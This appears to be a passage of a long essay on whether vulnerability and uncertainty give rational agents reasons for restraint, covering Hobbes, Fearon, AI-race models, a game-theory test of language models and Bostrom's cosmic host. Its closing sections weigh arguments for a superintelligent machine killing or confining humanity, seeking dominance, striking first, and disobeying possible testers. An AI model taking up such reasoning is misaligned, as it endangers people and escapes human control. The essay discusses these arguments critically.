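Having many values might make an agent more stable without making it rigid. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Francis Heylighen argues that organisms benefit from having many values, even when those values conflict. A bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it. Fear can make an animal run when it hears a twig snap, even if it was approaching something interesting. Each value also keeps the others from leading to extremes. Similarly, if corruption destroys one of an agent's ten values, the other nine still give it reasons to notice and repair the damage,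 while an agent that loses its only goal has no such reasons left.

The advantage depends on the values failing separately. A fault in the software that stores all ten could corrupt them together. Natural selection removed animals whose values systematically led them astray, but a machine's values may not have passed any comparable test. And if the values conflict too strongly, the agent may be unable to act consistently, much as a civilisation with irreconcilable factions may fall into civil war.

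Heylighen also argues that an agent ruled by a single goal couldn't cope with the real world, because it would have to consider every possible obstacle and every way of removing it. For example, if it replaced wooden beams with metal ones to stop termites, it would then have to deal with rust. Even a chess game with about 30 possible moves on each of 60 turns could go about 4 × 10⁸⁸ ways. Heylighen thinks we avoid such searches because our many values direct our attention to what is relevant. But a chess program can beat any human with only the goal of winning, because it uses rough estimates to decide which moves to examine. A single-goal agent could use similar shortcuts elsewhere, so Heylighen's case that plural values make agents robust is stronger than the case that agents can't function without them.

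An agent with many values will care about its neighbours only if some of those values concern them. The Gardeners might become much more stable by balancing ten different ideas of a good forest and still have no reason to protect the Archivists.

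## Risks from other agents

The argument from vulnerability is hardest to defend when agents are a danger to each other. The same fear of destruction that gives them a reason to help each other against an asteroid then gives them a reason to attack.

### Hobbes on equality and fear

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes observed that people are roughly equal in their power to kill, since even the weakest can kill the strongest by stealth or with help from others. So nobody can safely wait to find out what a neighbour intends. Hobbes thought the most reasonable way for a frightened person to protect himself was to strike first and keep subduing others until nobody left could threaten him.

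A few aggressors can make peaceful people behave aggressively. Hobbes thought that some people enjoy conquest and pursue it further than their safety requires. Others would happily live within modest limits, but if they only defend themselves, the conquerors will eventually become too strong to resist.

Vulnerability also gives people a reason to want peace, since they fear death and hope to live comfortably by their own work. By reasoning, they can arrive at terms under which each gives up the freedom to attack if the others do too. But whoever keeps such an agreement first can't be sure that the others will keep it. Hobbes's remedy was a ruler strong enough to punish anyone who broke it. The people he describes could accept steps 1 to 6 of the argument from vulnerability and still fight until the ruler changed their incentives.

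Hobbes thought that kings, who have no ruler above them, always face each other like armed gladiators. He considered this less miserable than a war among individuals, because the kings' subjects can still work and prosper behind their borders. Those borders offer much less protection against a weapon that could destroy a whole country.

### Hart and Hume on unequal agents

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, in *The Concept of Law* (1961), described the rules that a society needs if its members want to survive. He started from five facts: people are vulnerable to attack, roughly equal, only somewhat altruistic, short of resources, and limited in understanding and willpower. They therefore need rules against violence, some form of property, and a way of making binding promises. They also need penalties, mainly to protect people who obey willingly from those who would break the rules.

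Hart stressed that these facts could have been different. If people had impenetrable shells and could extract food from the air, rules against violence would lose much of their point. He also assumed that the members of a society want to survive. His account supports only rules of restraint, not a shared value. The rules may not even cover everyone, since many societies have protected a dominant group and enslaved the rest.

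David Hume described an extreme case of this in 1751. He imagined rational creatures living among us who were so weak that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment. Hume thought that our humanity should lead us to treat them gently, but that justice would not restrain us. They could own nothing, because they would keep only what we let them keep.

If the Counters became this strong relative to the Archivists, the Archivists would have to rely on the Counters' kindness, and a rational agent in the thin sense may have none. Vulnerability gives agents a reason for mutual restraint only while each can hurt the other, and Hobbes expected agents in that condition to strike first.

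### The arming game

Suppose two civilisations each choose whether to arm. The table shows what a civilisation gets from each choice.

| | Rival shows restraint | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| Show restraint | 10 | 0 |
| Arm | 7 | 4 |

This is an assurance game. A civilisation that is sure its rival will show restraint should show restraint too, because its payoff is then 10, compared with 7 if it arms. If it expects the rival to arm, it should also arm, because its payoff is then 4, compared with 0 if it shows restraint.

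A civilisation usually won't be sure that its rival will show restraint. If the rival does so with probability *p*, restraint is worth 10*p* and arming is worth 7*p* + 4(1 − *p*), or 4 + 3*p*. Restraint is better only if *p* is above 4/7, or about 57%. So a civilisation that thinks its rival has an even chance of showing restraint should arm, even if neither wants a conflict.

If arming alone is instead worth 12, because the armed side can take what the other has, then arming is worth 4 + 8*p*, which is more than 10*p* however trustworthy the rival is. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, so reassurance no longer helps.

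In both versions, each civilisation prefers mutual restraint to mutual arming. Which game they are playing depends on how much each could gain by arming alone.

### The security dilemma

In a security dilemma, what one agent does to become safer makes another less safe. For example, an agent that arms only to protect itself may still frighten its neighbours. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that the dilemma's severity depends on whether attack is easier than defence and whether others can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones.

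The worst case is when attack is easier than defence and the weapons for each look alike. Even a peaceful state then has to prepare to attack, and its neighbours can't tell it from an aggressive one. In the best case, defence is easier and looks different from attack. A peaceful state can then protect itself with fortresses, which can't be used to invade, and choosing them over tanks is evidence that it is peaceful.

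Many technologies can be used both to protect and to attack. Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro pointed out in 1994 that anyone who could push an asteroid away from a planet could also push one towards it. A shared defence against a cosmic risk may therefore give agents a new way to attack each other.

Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) describes how each side's fear of attack can increase the other's. A householder hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets a burglar who also has a gun. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may shoot because he thinks the householder is about to, and the householder may shoot because he thinks the burglar expects him to.

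In the first version of the arming game, even small doubts can lead peaceful sides to arm. Suppose each side thinks there is a 30% chance that the other is a conqueror who will arm regardless. If all peaceful rivals showed restraint, *p* would be 70%, above the 4/7 (about 57%) needed for restraint. But if there is also a 20% chance that a peaceful rival arms because it mistakes this side for a conqueror, *p* falls to 56%, just below the threshold. Each peaceful side should then arm, and once each realises that the other has reasoned the same way, *p* falls to zero.

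Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) doubts that mutual fear of attack is enough to start a war. If neither side wants to attack unless the other does, a small number of states should be able to resolve the problem by communicating. Fearon also cites Robert Powell's argument that rational adversaries wouldn't fall into Schelling's spiral at all. These arguments are more reassuring about states with diplomatic channels than about agents that have no time to talk or have never observed each other.

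### Why rational agents might still fight

War destroys things that the two sides could have divided. Suppose the Counters and the Gardeners dispute a territory worth 100 units, each has an even chance of winning all of it in a war, and each would lose 20 units by fighting, whether or not it won. Fighting is worth 30 units on average to each side, so both would prefer any division that gives each more than 30. Fearon shows that such bargains exist under very broad conditions. To explain a war between rational states, we therefore have to say what stops them from reaching such a bargain.

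The obstacle to compromise may be private information. In 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought his side had an even chance if it attacked at once. The Russians therefore refused to compromise. Japan couldn't persuade them by boasting about its army, because any state would boast before a negotiation. Explaining its plan of attack might have been more convincing, but could have ruined the plan.

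Agents that know everything about each other may still be unable to make credible promises. Suppose two sides dispute a territory worth 100 units, and whoever strikes first has a 75% chance of winning it. After subtracting the damage from fighting, a first strike is worth 55 units to either side. No division of the 100 units gives both sides 55, so at least one would gain by breaking any agreement. Both would still prefer an enforceable even split to a war.

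Repeated dealings often solve problems like this, because an agent that cheats loses the benefits of later cooperation. But in Fearon's example, two gunslingers both prefer peace to a gunfight, and each would most like to shoot the other in the back. The threat of later punishment doesn't protect them, however long they expect to be neighbours, because the one who is killed can't retaliate. Reciprocity therefore gives the least protection against the losses that the argument from vulnerability is about.

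Fearon thinks first-strike advantages are rarely large enough to rule out every bargain. European leaders in 1914 believed strongly in attacking first, but they had already lived at peace with the same weapons. More often, the advantage narrows the range of bargains that would last. If the first to strike won 65% of the time, a strike would be worth 45 units, and only divisions between 45 and 55 would last. Fearon adds that weapons which make total defeat more likely can discourage war if states care most about survival. This supports the argument from vulnerability, but only when the attacker also risks total defeat.

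### When power is shifting

Fearon thinks fear of a rival's growth motivates war more often than fear of a surprise attack does. Suppose the disputed territory yields 100 units every period, and both sides value each period at 90% of the one before, so owning it forever is worth 1,000 units. Each side loses 100 units in a war, and the winner gets the territory for good. The Gardeners have a 70% chance of winning a war today, but only a 20% chance from the next period on, because the Counters are growing faster.

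If the Gardeners attack now, they can expect 600 units. If they wait, the Counters will soon be able to demand 90 units per period, since the Gardeners would do no better by fighting than by accepting the remaining 10. Waiting is worth at most 190 units to the Gardeners, even if they get the territory's entire yield in the first period.

The Counters could promise the Gardeners 65 units per period forever. This would be worth 650 to the Gardeners and leave 350 for the Counters, who can expect only 200 from a war now. Both would be better off. But once the Counters were stronger, they would have no reason to keep the promise. The Gardeners should therefore attack, unless the Counters could become agents that reliably keep such promises, as the philosopher David Gauthier thought rational agents might.

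The Gardeners fear the peace they would later have to accept, even though they don't expect the Counters to attack them. Neither side has misunderstood the other. Fearon sees a similar motive in 1914, when the growth of Russian power made German leaders more willing to risk a general war. He notes that a rising state can sometimes avoid an attack by giving up part of its new strength. For this reason, great powers that gained territory in Europe sometimes let their rivals gain some too.

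States have no access to the remedy *Leviathan* proposes, a common ruler. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's reasoning to advanced AI, which might shift power very quickly, and argues that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of pre-emptive war over the technology.

### Races to build a dangerous technology

Agents can also destroy each other by rushing, even if none of them attacks. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly drawn capability and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

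A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if another team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* is the teams' enmity. At an enmity of 0, the teams don't care who wins, and at 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The table applies the paper's formulas to a case in which capability also ranges from 0 to 1, so abandoning all precautions can make up for the largest possible capability gap.

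| Teams | Enmity | Disaster if teams know nobody's capability | If each knows only its own | If each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

A shared aim could make everyone much safer by reducing enmity between teams. Two teams that mainly want somebody to succeed, whichever team it is, have much less reason to cut corners. More surprisingly, teams are also safer when they don't know any team's capability, including their own, because a leader that knows a rival is close behind will take more risks to stay ahead.

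People seem to take risks to catch up as well. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind in a simple race were more likely to choose unsafe development. They also responded to their opponent's earlier moves.

In the model in Polborn (2025), *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, fear of destruction has a better chance of restraining the players. Each player decides how powerful to make its version of a technology. Everyone is destroyed if the most powerful version exceeds some unknown level, so weaker versions add no risk. Otherwise, players with more powerful versions are more likely to win a prize. A player's payoff is 0 if it loses the contest and −1 if there is a catastrophe.

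The table shows the chance of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium that Polborn's formula allows, assuming that the prize is worth only a tenth of what a player would lose in a catastrophe and that the risk rises in proportion to power. A player whose technology is 10% more powerful than a single rival's wins about 57% of the time in the middle column and about 95% in the last column.

| Players | Catastrophe if a small lead helps a little | Catastrophe if a small lead is nearly decisive |
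|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7% | 42% |
| 5 | 4% | 32% |
| 10 | 3% | 21% |

Two players who both chose a completely safe level would each have an even chance of winning the prize, with no risk of catastrophe. They run a 42% risk instead because each could gain a lot by being slightly less careful than the other. In equilibrium everyone chooses the same level, which depends only on the player who values the prize most. A more cautious player who held back would lose its chance of winning without making anyone safer. Hirshleifer's optimism about weakest-link dangers doesn't apply here, because restraint also means giving up an advantage.

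There seems to be no general answer to whether more rivals make a race safer. Polborn finds that two players are the most dangerous number if the prize is worth no more than survival. With more players, a small increase in power is less likely to decide who wins, while being killed is just as bad for each of them. Armstrong and colleagues usually find that extra teams increase the danger. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) also cites a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting an industry's resources among more firms shifts the firms towards speed.

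### Stopping a race

In the models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Polborn, players mostly choose once, but real competitors can watch each other and slow down. In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he would also prefer that, but thought an agreement would be very hard to enforce.

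Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, quote this exchange and model two firms that can each permanently stop advancing a technology. A disaster would end both firms' profits, and the risk comes from advancing the technology, not from using what already exists. When the risk is low compared with the profits from advancing, each firm wants to continue regardless of what its rival does. When the risk is high, each wants to stop if and only if the other stops. A greater shared danger can therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game.

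If the firms can see immediately when one of them stops, every equilibrium ends the race no later than the point where the growth in profits that a firm could get by advancing alone equals the risk of disaster. But the risk may be very high by then. If advancing alone would raise a firm's profits by 10% a year, the race could continue until the risk of disaster reached 10% a year.

Slow information makes this worse, because a firm that stops may fall far behind before its rival notices and stops too. There are then equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. If each firm thinks it likely enough that its rival is a "crazy type" that will never stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Better information doesn't always help, because a firm that can quickly see its rival stop may prefer to wait for the rival to go first.

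*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a later model in which firms can pause and restart while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster is possible only while the leading firm's technology is ahead of safety. At low levels of risk, racing is an equilibrium but lasting restraint from a safe starting point is not. At intermediate levels both are equilibria, and at high levels restraint still is but racing is not. This supports the argument from vulnerability, since self-interest alone can sometimes produce restraint. However, both firms have to recognise the risk, and restraint is harder to sustain if they can hide new capabilities for a while.

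### Language models in dangerous games

*GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models show restraint in stories about serious dangers. GPT-5.1 wrote its 1,535 scenarios from a repository of AI risks, and each scenario has the structure of one of six simple games. In one, a defence minister must choose between limiting autonomous weapons and developing them faster, while a rival makes the same choice. Each of 15 models, including GPT-5.1, played both sides.

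The pair of choices with the highest total payoff came up 61% of the time. The table shows the results for three of the games. In chicken, each side does best by standing firm if the other yields, but both do worst if neither yields.

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98% | 70% | 92% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% | 91% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% | 91% |
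| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% | 26% | 87% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% | 54% |
| Average of all 15 | 47% | 57% | 77% |

An agent that cares only about its own payoff should never cooperate in a single-round prisoner's dilemma, but might well cooperate in a stag hunt. Gemini 3 Flash comes fairly close to this pattern. Claude 4.5 Opus and GPT-5.2 cooperated more in the prisoner's dilemma than in the stag hunt, so self-interest can't explain their behaviour.

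The results for chicken fit the argument from vulnerability better. DeepSeek V3.2 almost never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, but it usually did in chicken, where mutual aggression would have been its own worst outcome. This restraint seems to depend on the risk that the other side won't yield. In a separate test of ways to improve the outcomes, agreements and messages indicating that the other side would yield often led models to stand firm. Crashes rose from 6% to 38% with agreements and to 26% with messages.

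The models also cooperated less when the payoffs were more explicit. Adding numerical payoffs to the stories reduced the rate of socially best outcomes in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken by about 11 percentage points on average. When Cobben and colleagues removed the stories and showed only the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, models chose the self-interested option about 91% of the time. Much of the cooperation therefore seems to come from the stories, which weakens the case that clearer strategic reasoning will produce it. The choices were hypothetical, though, and the models might act differently with real weapons.

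### Making restraint safer

Inspections can make restraint rational even in a prisoner's dilemma. In the version of the arming game where arming alone is worth 12, suppose inspectors catch a cheat with probability *q*, early enough for the rival to arm too. Cheating is worth 12(1 − *q*) + 4*q*, which is less than the 10 from mutual restraint if *q* is above 25%. But if arming alone would bring total victory worth 100, inspectors would have to catch about 94% of cheats.

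Inspections can also reveal secrets that would help a rival win, as Japan's war plan would have. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race gives agents further reasons for secrecy. It also cites a 2020 count of 72 projects in 37 countries to build artificial general intelligence. Each additional project gives inspectors more to monitor, and even inspectors who can count missiles may have no way to check an AI system's goals.

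Deterrence works by threatening retaliation that would leave the attacker worse off than if it hadn't attacked. The victim or an ally must be able to retaliate after the attack, so Hume's defenceless creatures can't use deterrence. It also does nothing against an agent that wants everyone to die. Even a very reliable deterrent can fail by accident or misjudgement. A deterrent with a 1% chance of failing each year has about a 37% chance of lasting a century.

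A stronger defence can reduce the need for trust. In the first version of the arming game, if fortifications raise the payoff for restraint against an armed rival from 0 to 3, restraint becomes the better choice when *p* is above 25%, instead of 57%. If they raise that payoff above 4, a civilisation should show restraint whatever it expects of its rival.

But defence can undermine deterrence. A state with a perfect shield against missiles could attack without fearing retaliation, so its rivals would have reason to strike before it finished the shield. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences, hoping that each would be safer by leaving itself open to attack.

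### Safety through dominance

An agent could also try to become so powerful that nobody can threaten it. Polborn's model gives this idea some support, since a developer with no competitors would choose a safer level of technology. Hobbes's ruler keeps the peace in a similar way.

However, an agent may have a strong reason to gamble on becoming the ruler. In the earlier model, an agent gains one unit of value for each period it survives. If its rivals and all other dangers together give it a 2% risk of destruction per period, its expected future value is 49 units. If becoming the ruler would reduce that risk to 0.1%, its expected future value would rise to 999 units. Even if a failed attempt meant certain destruction, the agent should try if its chance of success were above about 5%.

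If the risk under coexistence were only 0.2% per period, the agent's future would be worth 499 units without an attack, and it would need about a 50% chance of success to justify attacking. Verification, deterrence and defence can therefore both make attacks less likely to succeed and give potential attackers more to lose. But patient agents that see coexistence as very dangerous may fight for dominance even if none of them wants power for its own sake.

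Dominance by one agent also leaves the others vulnerable to it. John Locke made this objection to absolute monarchy, mocking the idea that people would protect themselves from polecats and foxes by putting themselves at the mercy of lions. Hobbes could reply that a king's strength comes from his subjects, so he has a reason to keep them alive and prosperous. A dominant machine that built its own power stations and repaired itself would not have that reason.

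## Uncertainty about stronger or unseen agents

Suppose the Counters become the dominant power. They control every star system they can see, they repair their own machines, and neither the Archivists nor the Gardeners can hurt them. Fear of retaliation no longer gives them a reason to spare either neighbour. But they can't be sure that nobody stronger exists. If they have reason to fear agents they have never seen, the argument from vulnerability might apply even to them.

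### The cosmic host

*AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom, 2024) uses "cosmic host" to mean the agent or group of agents whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. Its members might be galaxy-spanning civilisations, superintelligent machines, the operators of a simulation, or gods. The paper is a draft in outline form, and Bostrom claims only that such a host "probably" exists.

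Bostrom could be right in several ways. If space is infinite and roughly the same everywhere, it contains infinitely many advanced civilisations. Some theories in physics imply that there are other universes. We might also live in a computer simulation, in which case somebody is running it. Bostrom is much less confident that the observable universe contains other civilisations, which he considers very far from certain and arguably not even likely.

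A host could exist without physically endangering the Counters. If a civilisation is far enough away, the space in between expands too fast for even light to cross it. But a simulator could switch the Counters off at any moment.

Bostrom describes how distant members of the host might still have some influence. They could predict how the Counters will behave, and use that prediction to decide how to treat things the Counters care about. For example, a distant civilisation might compute digits of pi only if it expects the Counters to spare their neighbours. This gives the Counters a reason to be kind only if they guess that somebody is making such an offer and care about digits they will never see.

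Bostrom leaves open whether the host's members are at war, indifferent to each other or fully united. He suggests several ways they could come to share norms. Advanced societies that take advice from machines and can redesign themselves may drift towards similar values. Machines that escape their makers' control might all depart from their makers' intentions in the same way. Members who meet could develop rules as human societies do. Even enemies may want a rule that neither can establish alone, as when two countries at war both wish for an arbitrator strong enough to stop them.

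Bostrom thinks that if there are cosmic norms, we have prudential and moral reasons to respect them. The prudential reason is that the host may affect what happens to us or to things we care about. One of the moral reasons resembles courtesy. If everyone else in a shared sleeping compartment wants the window open, a traveller has reason to leave it open, even if he is strong enough to close it. The host may also understand morality better than we do, since it presumably understands almost everything better.

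The Counters are rational only in the thin sense, so moral reasons won't motivate them. Bostrom makes the same distinction about superintelligent machines. He expects them to follow cosmic norms as far as prudence requires, but says that acting on moral reasons may require moral motives. He adds that some prudential reasons may depend on particular kinds of uncertainty, which a better informed civilisation might no longer have.

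Cosmic norms might not favour survival either. Bostrom describes an extreme case in which a machine aligned with the cosmic host would shut itself down if it concluded that the host preferred it not to exist. He thinks the host may want humanity to build a superintelligence, and may therefore dislike anything that makes us more likely to permanently fail to do so, such as extinction. But this gives the host a reason to care about our survival only while it expects to like what we build.

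Bostrom also notes that agents with similar aims may not benefit each other. If every existing superintelligence wants high reward for itself, a new machine that wants the same for itself does the others little good. He suspects that the host would care more about how cooperative a new machine is than about its goals, and that its cooperativeness may depend on how easily it is satisfied. Most people would much prefer a guaranteed galaxy to a 1% chance of a hundred, and a machine with the opposite preference would be harder to cooperate with.

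### A ladder of assumptions

A critical essay from 2026 lists the assumptions behind Bostrom's draft in order, with each depending on the ones before it. The first is that some version of rationality is a useful guide to alien and artificial minds. The next are that at least some advanced civilisations can coordinate on a large scale, that they have stable preferences about the cosmos as a whole, and that some of those preferences give us moral or prudential reasons to comply. The last is that a superintelligence could find out what those preferences are.

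If each of these five assumptions has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is about 33%. If each has a 50% chance, that falls to about 3%. A 3% chance could still matter to an agent with a great deal to lose, if it would give up little by obeying the norms.

The essay raises particular doubts about the first rung. Evolution often equips animals with simple rules that suit their surroundings and fail elsewhere. Octopuses, for example, are clever and dexterous but have never needed technology such as radio telescopes. The astronomer Charles Lineweaver concluded from the history of life on Earth that evolution does not tend to produce humanlike intelligence. Alien minds might therefore pursue their ends very effectively without planning, bargaining or predicting each other in ways we would recognise. Others might have no interest in distant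 regions, or might lose their intelligence once their environment no longer surprises them.

For agents that do reflect and cooperate, the paper proposes a minimal set of norms. Under these norms, agents should keep their beliefs accurate, give some weight to every being that matters morally, put the prevention of extreme suffering first, and compromise with distant agents to the extent that their choices are linked. They should also be cautious, preferring reversible choices and avoiding permanent commitments and irreversible losses of value.

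The author suggests that any rational agent facing uncertainty in a large cosmos would have instrumental reasons to adopt these norms. That seems right for accurate beliefs, which help with nearly every goal. The Counters also have some reason to be cautious, since they might later find a use for something they destroyed. But they would weigh losses by their own standards. If they burned the Archivists' songs, they would lose some information of doubtful use, while every year they left a star unused, they would irreversibly lose energy for computing. Uncertainty alone gives them no reason to prioritize reducing suffering, and the author accepts that people who don't share this priority may leave it out.

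Some early tests with language models also suggest that convergence would not be easy. In these tests, language models amended a starting set of principles into two versions, one that assumed 10% confidence in cosmic norms and one that assumed 90%. Several models then answered 30 moral dilemmas under these principles. GPT-5.1 generally favoured reducing suffering and Claude Opus 4.5 favoured human welfare. Gemini 3 Pro was the easiest to move towards the cosmic norms. These models learned from much the same human writing, so their disagreement makes agreement among aliens seem less likely. However, their makers also train them to have particular values, which a superintelligence might revise.

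### Cooperation without contact

Light takes thousands of years to cross a galaxy, so distant civilisations may be unable to negotiate or punish anyone. Some decision theorists think they could cooperate anyway. In one version of the arming game, each side gets 10 if both show restraint and 4 if both arm. If only one side arms, it gets 12 and the other gets nothing. If two machines with identical programs play this game without communicating, each will do whatever the other does, so a machine can expect 10 if it shows restraint and 4 if it arms.

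Evidential decision theory recommends the act that would be the best evidence of a good outcome, which here is restraint. Causal decision theory, in its usual form, considers only an act's effects. It recommends arming, because one machine can't affect the other's choice and arming leads to a better outcome for it whatever that choice is. Agents following either theory choose means to their goals, so the thin notion of rationality doesn't determine whether the machines should cooperate.

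The players don't have to be identical. If the other machine makes the same choice with probability *c*, an evidential agent values restraint at 10*c* and arming at 4*c* + 12(1 − *c*). Restraint is better if *c* is above two thirds, so an agent that sees only a 60% chance of a matching choice should arm.

Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) extends this reasoning to the whole universe. A very large universe probably contains agents who reason much as we do but want other things. If we take their values into account, that is evidence that they take ours into account. For instance, if the Counters planted a few forests, they could infer that forest-loving agents in other galaxies are probably computing a few digits.

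Nobody has to check that the others keep their side, just as a machine doesn't have to check on its copy. In an invitation to comment on a draft of the paper, Oesterheld explained that an agent may even help someone who can't return the help, because this makes it more likely that similar agents elsewhere will help when they are in the same position. This would give the Counters a reason to treat the defenceless Archivists well, though Hume thought only kindness could give them one.

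However, this reason applies only to an unusual kind of agent. The Counters must believe that enough distant agents reason as they do, accept a decision theory that treats their own choice as evidence of what those agents choose, and care about digits in places they can never visit. An agent whose only aim is "that I survive" gains nothing from the goodwill of civilisations that can neither harm nor rescue it. So the fear of death, from which the argument from vulnerability starts, can't motivate this form of cooperation, though an agent-neutral aim such as "that there be more digits" can.

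Treutlein (2023) shows in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* that if the agents want an outcome where none of them could do better without another doing worse, they must all maximise the same weighted sum of their goals. The Counters and their distant partners would then act as if they had a single shared value, although each would accept it only for the sake of its own goal.

The agents would have to choose the weights without talking. Treutlein suggests that they might settle on the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of everyone's gains compared with having no agreement. But it isn't clear what "no agreement" means when no bargaining takes place. Some agents might also do better by compromising only with each other. Two agents who cooperate can leave a third worse off than if nobody had cooperated.

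The gains also depend heavily on how common it is for agents to have other goals. The table applies Treutlein's approach to two kinds of agent in identical situations. Each agent divides its resources between its own goal and the other kind's goal, and the value to each goal rises with the square root of the resources it receives.

| Chance that another cooperating agent has the other goal | Share of resources each gives to the other goal | Gain from cooperating |
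|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 41% |
| 25% | 10% | 5% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.005% |

When the chance is already small, halving it cuts the gain to about a quarter. An agent that expects few partners therefore offers little and can expect even less in return. Treutlein finds that the gains fall more slowly if value rises with the logarithm of resources, because adding resources to a goal that already has plenty then produces less value.

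We also know very little about what distant agents want. Oesterheld thinks we can get at least weak evidence, and he mostly advises promoting ordinary cooperation, moral pluralism and moral reflection. He would leave the details to our descendants, who should be better at working out how to benefit others. People who accept his reasoning therefore have another reason to avoid extinction, since leaving the details to descendants requires having some. Few researchers have worked on the idea, and the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* of this work says the subject is not currently one of the organisation's priorities.

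### Letters to a future machine

Some people have tried to use these ideas to persuade machines that don't exist yet. In *Message to Any Future AI*, Turchin (2021) argues to a machine such as a paperclip maximiser that sparing humanity will get it more paperclips. He expects such a machine to read what people have written about AI, so he published his arguments where it could find them.

Turchin's main argument is that the machine might be in a test. His minimum estimates are a 50% chance that the machine is in a simulation, a 10% chance that the simulation is there to test its behaviour, and a 10% chance that the test is about how it treats its creators. Together these give a 0.5% chance that somebody will switch it off if it kills us. He thinks looking after humanity would take less than a millionth of its resources, so the expected benefit is at least 5,000 times what it would give up.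 For a machine that ruled a galaxy, a millionth would still be the energy of about 100,000 stars.

The three probabilities are guesses, but the result would still favour humanity if their product were a thousand times too high. Donald Hobson, who also criticised Neyer, raised a more basic objection. If the machine wants paperclips only in the real world, nothing it does in a simulation matters to it, so it should act as if its world were real. Turchin replies that the testers may release a copy into the real world only if the simulated machine behaves well. He adds that real observers, such as aliens or another AI, may be watching and may refuse to deal with a machine that betrayed its makers.

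The standard objection to Pascal's wager also applies here. The wager holds that even a small chance of an infinite reward justifies believing in God, but for every god who rewards belief, we can imagine another who punishes it. Similarly, the testers might be testing whether the machine pursues paperclips without being distracted by pity, and punish mercy. If there is a 0.5% chance that they punish cruelty and a 0.4% chance that they punish mercy, the difference of 0.1% is still a thousand times what the machine would give up by showing mercy. But if the machine has no idea which is more likely, the argument gives it no reason to choose either mercy or cruelty.

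Turchin answers that the two choices aren't symmetrical, because a machine can later reverse a decision to spare humanity but not a decision to kill everyone. This is a good reason to wait if waiting is safe. A young machine may think it isn't, since the people it spares could switch it off or build a rival.

An open letter to future superintelligences, published online in 2023, makes many of the same points and adds others. A machine that takes humanity's property by force may lose the trust of other machines it wants to trade with. It may also have to send agents to distant stars, where light-speed delays would make them hard to control. By sparing its makers, it could help establish a custom that protects it from those agents.

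A published rebuttal, also written partly for machines to read, responds to each of the letter's reasons. Its author accepts that humans might turn out to be useful, but argues that preserving sloths doesn't require a billion of them, and that a few thousand people in a space station would likewise be enough to preserve humans. He compares the simulation argument to religion, with its threats and rewards, and argues that a machine should risk disobeying possible testers because it will never be free if it always obeys them. He also thinks that most advanced aliens are probably machines and might side with a machine against its makers.

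The point about sloths is the strongest. Option value and curiosity are reasons to keep a sample of humanity, but they provide little guidance on how the sample should live, and one reader of the open letter worried that it might lead to great suffering instead of extinction. The point about freedom is weaker, because a paperclip maximiser wants freedom only insofar as freedom helps it make paperclips. If it can have nearly the whole universe by giving up one millionth of its resources, it has little reason to rebel.

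Another reader, arguing as the machine, replied that it would keep humans only until it had worked out the best strategy. Neyer's argument from hidden dependencies is limited in the same way, because uncertainty protects weaker agents only while it lasts, and a powerful agent has good reasons to reduce it.

### Hiding, expanding and striking first

An agent that fears unseen observers might hide from them, whereas these arguments assume it will try to impress them. It can stop broadcasting, keep its settlements few and let others reveal themselves first. The Archivists could do this easily, because a small library needs little power. The Counters would find it much harder, because a planet-sized computer would give off enough heat to be conspicuous from far away.

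Hiding makes other forms of cooperation harder. The Archivists couldn't warn the Gardeners about an exploding star, or contribute to a common shield, without giving away their position. An agent in hiding also has a reason to worry about neighbours that broadcast. Suppose the Counters see a 2% chance that a guardian would destroy them if they killed the Archivists, and a 3% chance that a hunter would follow the Archivists' broadcasts and destroy the Counters if they left the Archivists free. The Counters could avoid both risks by holding the Archivists captive and stopping their broadcasts.

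Other fears favour rapid expansion. If the unseen agents are no stronger than the Counters, whoever claims the nearby galaxies first will have more resources in any later conflict and more places to survive a disaster. If they are much stronger, the Counters should probably stay small, because an agent that seems to want the whole universe makes itself everyone's enemy. The Counters don't know which case they are in. They can't strike first at an enemy they haven't found, but they can destroy young civilisations before these mature or attract attention, as in the hypothesis Naudé describes.

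The possible observers may also want opposite things. Aliens who keep Earth as a nature reserve would presumably dislike a machine that rebuilt the solar system. Bostrom's host might welcome a cooperative superintelligence and be disappointed if nobody built one. A simulator might be studying how civilisations fail, and have no preference about whether this one does. An agent can't satisfy them all, so it has to estimate which observers are likely, how much power they have over it and what they would do.

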